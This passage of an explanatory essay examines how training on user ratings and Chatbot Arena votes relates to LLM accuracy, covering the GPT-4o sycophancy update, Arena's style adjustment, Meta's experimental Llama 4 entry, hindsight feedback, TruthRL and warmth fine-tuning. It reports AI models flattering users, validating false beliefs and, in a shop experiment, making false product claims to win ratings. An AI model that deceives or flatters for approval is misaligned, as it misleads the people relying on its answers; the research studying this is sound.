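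The explanation is more tentative. OpenAI "believe[s]" that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. In its first account, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also said there that it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, whereas in the second account it called the reward based on them an addition. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but the accounts don't explain the difference.

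Changes that pass tests separately can still fail when combined. Suppose the primary reward scores the correct "no" about the medicine half a point above the false "yes", while each of three new signals scores the "yes" one point above the "no". If one new signal gets 15% of the total weight and the primary reward keeps 85%, the "no" still leads by about 0.28 points. If all three get 15% each, the primary reward keeps only 55%, and the "yes" leads by about 0.18 points. OpenAI did not publish its weights or claim that all its changes were reward signals, so this is only one possible explanation of the failure.

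To find the cause, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without the thumbs-based reward, and then without each of the other changes. Neither account describes such a test. The case is good evidence that a major developer can release a more sycophantic model to very many people while its user measures improve, but it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-based reward. Williams and colleagues could attribute harmful behaviour to thumbs-up ratings because they trained on little else, although their users were simulated.

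The accounts also contain no measurements of factual accuracy from before or after the update. Most of the behaviour OpenAI describes is bad judgment and empty praise, which need not involve a false statement. The less accurate version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues tested was released in March, before the update, so the update cannot explain their result.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' conversations with the model, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release.

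It also said it would revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that people tire of after a week, but it would help less with false answers whose harm users don't trace to the chatbot. For example, a woman who is wrongly told that she can drink while taking her medicine might have two drinks and feel unwell the next day. If she never connects this with the chatbot's answer, she may remain satisfied for months.

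### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

OpenAI's trial was private, but Chatbot Arena publishes a ranking based on a similar kind of judgment. The research organisation LMSYS started the site in 2023, and it was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on its votes. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two models and may continue the conversation before voting that one is better, that they are tied or that both are bad. The site chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote, so a company's reputation can't influence it.

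The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with a strength β for each chatbot in place of the reward for each answer. Unlike a simple share of wins, this accounts for some chatbots facing stronger opponents than others. The strengths are published on the scale used for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points about 53%. Whether an answer was true affects the scores only through the votes.

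Voters do notice some errors. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that experts who judged a sample of the same comparisons agreed with the voters 72–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time. The paper attributes the experts' disagreements with each other mostly to prompts without a single right answer, and the remaining gap of five to ten points mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The votes are therefore informative about quality, but on perhaps one comparison in ten or twenty the voter seems to have missed something an expert would have caught.

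The score also depends on who visits and what they ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters and that its visitors are disproportionately software developers. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to just over half by January 2025. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that voters' standards have risen. If so, a model could collect more "both are bad" votes without becoming less accurate.

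### Adjusting for length and formatting

In August 2024 the operators tried to separate the style of an answer from its substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features to the formula: the answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The chance that A wins becomes

σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄),

where each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, divided by their total and then normalised. Dividing by the total makes the gap between 20 and 40 tokens count for much more than the gap between 500 and 520. Each γ is the estimated effect of a feature on the vote. The new β is the model's strength after the adjustment.

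Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If normalising here means dividing by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's answer wins 56% of the time. The table shows how the adjustment changed some models' ranks.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
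|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus moved more in the rankings when LMSYS adjusted for formatting than when it adjusted for length, although length matters more across all the votes. A model's rank depends both on how much voters reward a feature and on how far the model's style differs from its rivals'. Long answers tend to have more lists, so adjusting for formatting alone removes some of the effect of length. LMSYS estimated the effect of lists at 0.111 when it left length out of the formula.

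Adjusted scores do not measure accuracy, because they still include the effects of confident wording, warmth and agreement with the user, and the adjustment may also remove some real quality. For example, an answer to a reasoning question that sets out its steps is longer and may also be right more often. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and calls the analysis observational. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and to five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. LMArena concedes a similar problem there, since a positive tone may go together with a better answer.

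### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, three weeks before the GPT-4o update. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, but the score came from an "experimental chat version", not the model that people could download.

The experimental version ranked second but, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), fell to fifth after the adjustment for style. The operators then published more than 2,000 of its contests, which showed it writing long, heavily formatted replies with many emoticons. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes their statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators also changed their rules. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when they added it.

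Length and formatting explain only part of the experimental version's success, because adjusting for them lowered it by only three places, while the downloadable version was 30 places below it. The rest may come from emoji, tone or other things voters liked, and the experimental version may also have been better in ways that matter. The ranks don't show whether it was more or less truthful.

The 32nd place is just as hard to interpret. The Decoder notes that score differences were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company Artificial Analysis gave the downloadable Maverick 49 out of 100 on its combined index of standard tests, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one point behind GPT-4o. Maverick's score rose by a point when the testers began to accept "The best answer is A" as a valid reply.

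Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test questions and attributed the uneven quality to early technical problems at the services that ran the model. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

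### Choosing the version that voters prefer

Singh and colleagues found that the experimental Maverick was one of many such entries. They examined about two million contests and records on 243 models, and counted 27 private Meta models on the site in the month before the Llama 4 release. Google had 10 between January and March 2025. A company could test many versions and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Cohere entered private models as part of the study.

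Publishing only the best of many scores raises the published score for two reasons. The first is luck, because a score based on a limited number of votes contains random error. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between them. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true level. The second reason is that voters do prefer some versions to others. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, although chance could also explain that gap.

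Arena disputes much of the paper. It calculates that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It also notes that the identical copies' scores are statistically indistinguishable. Arena objects that the paper's largest estimate, a gain of about 100 points, comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread between versions. The paper gives inconsistent figures for this gain, with about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena replies to the criticism about access that any company may test several versions and that its policy has been public since March 2024.

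Arena is probably right that new votes remove the effect of luck. They do not remove the effect of choosing the version that voters prefer, and Arena does not want them to, because it sees helping companies find their best model as a benefit. But if "best" means the one voters prefer, picking it from 27 candidates is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, and it can favour a version that only sounds more certain.

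The operators accepted some of the criticism. They promised to state the rules on private tests more explicitly and to mark retired models. If a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, the operators will also label the released model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on data from the site improves a model in general or only on prompts like the site's. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model three times, with the same amount of training but different shares of Arena data. They measured each version's win rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

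| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. In the Tülu 3 results, too, preference training raised the win rate but not the recall of obscure facts. Arena correctly objects that no people voted in this experiment, so it does not show that a model could gain as much on the real leaderboard. MMLU also does not measure how often a model makes false claims in conversation, which could change even if its knowledge stayed the same. Still, the experiment shows that a judge's preference for a model can rise greatly without any gain in the model's knowledge.

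### Preference scores and accuracy across models

Comparisons between different companies' models give more favourable results. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) compares the Arena scores of 17 models with their accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions that the researchers had translated into European languages. The models that people preferred generally got more questions right in every language, with correlations ranging from 0.60 in Czech to 0.78 in Portuguese.

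*Auto-Arena* (2024) reports weaker correlations for nine models, based on their ranks instead of their scores.

| Test | Rank correlation with Arena scores | How it grades answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 0.37 | Against a correct option |
| MMLU | 0.56 | Against a correct option |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 0.82 | A language model's preference |
| MT-Bench | 0.83 | A language model's preference or rating |
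| Arena-Hard | 0.86 | A language model's preference |

The tests that imitate human preferences predict the Arena ranking much better than the tests with correct answers do. However, with only nine models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the figures for GPQA and MMLU are compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one. Arena-Hard has an additional advantage because its prompts come from the Arena site.

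Even a strong correlation between models would not show that raising a model's ratings makes it more accurate. Larger and better pretrained models tend to know more and write better, which raises both their accuracy and their ratings. Suppose that three models are 40%, 60% and 80% accurate and have Arena scores of 1000, 1100 and 1200. Their developers then tune a copy of each for preference, which raises its score by 50 points and lowers its accuracy by five percentage points. Across all six models, the correlation between score and accuracy is still 0.90, even though each tuned copy is less accurate than its original.

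A buyer choosing between two unfamiliar models can therefore treat a much higher Arena score as some evidence of greater accuracy. A rise in the score after a developer tunes a single model is much weaker evidence, because most of the correlation between score and accuracy comes from differences in size and pretraining, which tuning doesn't change.

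## Experiments that change what the training rewards

When a model becomes less truthful after training on ratings, the cause could be the ratings or the optimisation itself. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the same starting model and algorithm and changing only what the training rewards. If the answers then become more accurate, the harm came from the reward. Wen and colleagues' results already suggested this, because their reading and programming models became more accurate when the training rewarded only correctness. Other researchers have changed when raters judge the answers, how "I don't know" is rewarded and what makes one answer preferable to another. One group instead trained models to use a warm tone, which people like.

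### Rating an answer after its consequences

In Liang and colleagues' shop experiments, training on immediate ratings led the assistant to make false claims. A second version of the experiments used hindsight feedback. After the simulated customer decided what to buy, a language model simulated the outcome, such as whether the purchase met her requirement. She chose between two shops' assistants only after learning this outcome.

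An immediate rating depends on the customer's guess about how the purchase will turn out. The assistant can influence that guess, but it can't change which features the product has. The simulator may be wrong about the outcome, but as long as its prediction doesn't depend on the assistant's claims, the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. In the medicine example, a rater would judge the answer that told the woman it was safe to drink only after learning that she had two drinks and felt ill.

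Liang and colleagues also prove that more hindsight brings ratings closer to the true value of the advice. For a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model and sees the next N steps, the effect of everything she hasn't seen is at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ),

where R is the range of possible rewards at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. If R is 1 and γ is 0.5, this limit falls from 1 with no hindsight to about 0.03 after five steps. The proof does not cover a simulator that gets the facts wrong.

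Partial hindsight gives the customer limited information about the outcome, mainly about the product she bought. Oracle hindsight gives her the full facts about every product. The table shows the simulated results for Llama-2-7b, with the ratings converted to the five-point scale. True utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys an unsuitable product.

| Algorithm and feedback | Average rating | Average true utility |
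|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate | 4.9 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 3.8 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight from a weaker simulator | 4.0 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate | 4.9 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 3.7 | 0.18 |

Hindsight turned a harmful assistant into a mildly useful one with both algorithms, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the harm. The improvement is still modest in absolute terms, since a customer who ignored the assistant and bought nothing would score 0. When the assistant's own seven-billion-parameter model replaced Llama-3.1-70B as the simulator, the simulated outcomes were less accurate, but most of the benefit remained.

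Ratings and utility rose together during training with hindsight. The final ratings were about a point lower than with immediate feedback, though Liang and colleagues still call them high. Timing may explain part of the gap, because customers who know the outcome have more reason to give a low rating, but the paper does not make clear when customers gave each rating.

When Llama-3-8b gave advice on restaurants and online courses, hindsight feedback again raised utility substantially. Hindsight training in the shop also raised average accuracy on TrustLLM's hallucination tests from 44% to 50%, whereas immediate feedback slightly lowered it.

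Partial hindsight leaves some room for deception. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The product list included one at $950 and another at $770, but the assistant told her that only the $950 model met her requirement. She bought it and then learned that it did have adjustable racks, so she had no reason to complain, although she had paid $180 too much. Oracle hindsight would have revealed the cheaper model.

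The method also depends on accurate information about the consequences. In the shop example, the answer could be checked against a product list. If a simulator made the same mistake about the medicine as the woman, it would predict that she went home from the party feeling fine, and the rater would reward the false answer.

### Giving "I don't know" its own reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of rewarding factual accuracy directly, without using ratings. The two-level reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-level reward is the same except that "I don't know" gets 0.

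Under either reward, a model that has probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average when it answers.

| Chance of being right | Answering, either reward | "I don't know", two-level | "I don't know", three-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | −1 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.4 | −1 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.4 | −1 | 0 |

Under the two-level reward, the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. Binary benchmarks create the same incentive, but this reward acts on the model directly during training. Under the three-level reward, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

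The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), needs no estimate of p. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a group of four contains one right answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know". Under the two-level reward the average is −0.5, so "I don't know" is half a point below average and becomes less likely. Under the three-level reward the average is −0.25, so "I don't know" is above average and becomes more likely. Wei and colleagues say that any group containing a correct answer discourages abstention, but by their own formula this is true only when right answers outnumber wrong ones.

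They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives average results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with access to retrieved documents, as percentages of all questions. Another language model judged the answers. R-Tuning uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to say "I don't know" when it cannot answer a question. RLKF is an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to refuse questions it does not know the answer to.

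| Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| RLHF | 42.9 | 49.6 | 7.5 |
| RLKF | 37.0 | 35.4 | 27.6 |
| GRPO, two-level reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| GRPO, three-level reward (TruthRL) | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The two GRPO rows are the cleanest comparison, because only the reward for "I don't know" differs. The three-level reward cut wrong answers by 29 points and correct ones by 8, so roughly one in five of the additional abstentions replaced a correct answer. The RLHF row is less informative, because Wei and colleagues do not describe the preferences behind it.

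TruthRL training raised the share of correct answers in some tests but not all. Without retrieved documents, Llama's share of correct answers fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%, while its share of wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 22.7% correct to 18.6%, and from 61.4% wrong to 12.9%. After training, it declined to answer more than two thirds of the questions. A user who wants an answer may find such a model of little use, even though the answers it does give are right much more often.

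Developers can change how readily a model abstains by changing the reward for "I don't know". If that reward is *a* points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a* on CRAG.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answer if chance is above | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
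| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They recommend the middle value because it has the best score for correct answers minus wrong ones. That score is identical to the three-level training reward, so it was likely to favour the middle value. Raising the reward for abstention to 0.5 lowers wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct ones by 6.1. That trade-off would be poor for questions about film awards but possibly good for questions about medicines. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* proposes letting users make this trade-off themselves by setting a confidence threshold. Its reward trains the model to estimate its chance of being right and to abstain when that chance falls below the threshold.

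Another option is to have the model always answer and state its confidence c. Wei and colleagues describe one such method, RLCR, whose reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages −0.4 if it states 100% confidence and 0.09, the highest possible average, if it states 30%. This reward encourages the model to state its confidence honestly, but the model still answers such questions wrongly 70% of the time, and the user has to take the stated confidence into account.

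A factual reward can also fail if the checker is poor. If the checker rejects too many valid answers, the safest policy for the model is to decline to answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers during training with a simple rule, the trained model made errors on only 3.6% of CRAG questions. However, its score for correct answers minus wrong ones was −3.6, so it got almost none right and declined about 96%.

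The TruthRL paper also tested DPO, which left 51.1% of answers wrong on average, compared with 18.8% for TruthRL. It attributes the gap to GRPO's use of fresh answers during training. But the labels also differed. For DPO, "I don't know" was the preferred answer only if all 256 attempts at a question had been wrong, so the training still favoured answering a question that the model got right once in 256 tries. Either the change of algorithm or the different threshold for abstaining could account for much of the gap.

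### Preferring the more factual answer

Correctness is easy to reward when questions are short and have reference answers. For longer texts, researchers have kept preference tuning but changed how the preferred answers are chosen. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used DPO without human labels. An automatic score ranks several answers to a prompt by how factual they seem, and the model learns to favour the higher-ranked ones. The score comes either from comparing the text with an external source or from a model's confidence in its claims.

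Llama-2 tuned in this way got a significantly larger share of its claims right on new topics than Llama-2 with RLHF did. DPO is also a standard method for training on people's preferences, so this is further evidence that which answer is preferred matters more than how the model learns from it. However, a model can be confident about a misconception, and training on the confidence score would then reinforce it. As with FActScore, a model can also raise its share of correct claims by leaving out whatever it is less sure of.

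FLAME (2024), a method by S.-C. Lin, Gao and colleagues, applied factuality-aware training to the wider alignment process. Later work has dealt with flaws in the labels. A preferred answer may be more factual overall but still contain errors, and ordinary DPO makes the whole answer more likely, including the errors. *Mask-DPO* (2025) uses an automatic checker to label each sentence and scores each answer by its share of correct sentences. Training then uses only the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. If the preferred answer about the woman's medicine has nine true sentences and one that says alcohol is fine, training uses only the nine true sentences from that answer.

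*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies DPO to summaries, which can be checked against the source text without outside knowledge. Automatic measures of consistency are imperfect, so the paper combines several. This may make the flaws of any one measure harder to exploit, but the combined score is still a proxy and can be overoptimised, as can a reward model trained on people's choices.

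### Training a warmer model

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the converse experiment. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while preserving the meaning and the facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. This training used no reward model or human preferences, so it was not RLHF.

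People rated the fine-tuned models' replies as warmer than the originals. The models also made more errors on all four tests.

| Test | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo (conspiracy theories) | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.9 points |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from original rates of between 4% and 35%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average and presumably describes particular models and conditions. The gap in error rates between warm and original models widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It narrowed to 5.2 points when the user showed admiration or deference towards the model.

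Several controls support warmth as the cause. The most important was fine-tuning three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Their error rates changed by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning on these conversations does not by itself explain the increase in errors. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), had run this control on only two models. The warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but the increase in errors was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on mathematics and the multiple-choice test MMLU, apart from an 8.6-point fall on MMLU for Llama-8b, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would have missed most of the change.

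Simply instructing three of the models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. For instance, the rewritten replies may have validated the user more, and a model that learns to validate people will also validate their mistakes.

The experiment shows that a change of style can reduce accuracy even when nobody rewards falsehood. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and lower accuracy may be linked because raters reward warmth at the expense of accuracy. Another possibility is that models learn the link from human writing, since people often soften the truth when they are being kind. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because all five models had already had post-training before it began.

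### Whether accuracy and satisfaction can rise together

The best evidence that they can comes from the human study by Liang and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned 100 people to shop with the assistant trained on immediate ratings and another 100 to shop with one trained on partial hindsight. Both groups rated their assistant before and after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

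| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Hindsight training substantially improved people's purchases and their later satisfaction. It made no clear difference to first ratings, which differed by 0.05 points with a margin of error of about 0.3. A company that recorded only first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. First ratings correlated with the quality of the purchase only for the hindsight-trained assistant.

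This result applies to people who chose among three products with one stated requirement, spent none of their own money, and learned within minutes whether they had chosen well. The study shows that hindsight feedback is better than immediate feedback. It doesn't show that hindsight feedback makes people happier than no further training would, because no group used the original assistant.

Evidence from the other interventions is more limited. Wei and colleagues did not measure user ratings, and much of TruthRL's improvement comes from declining to answer. In the earlier experiment on quality ratings, refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings more than a factual error did. Users might therefore like the more truthful model less, at least until a wrong answer harms them. The correctness reward that Wen and colleagues used also raised accuracy but did little to increase human approval.

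Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They leave open whether either approach would preserve both qualities.
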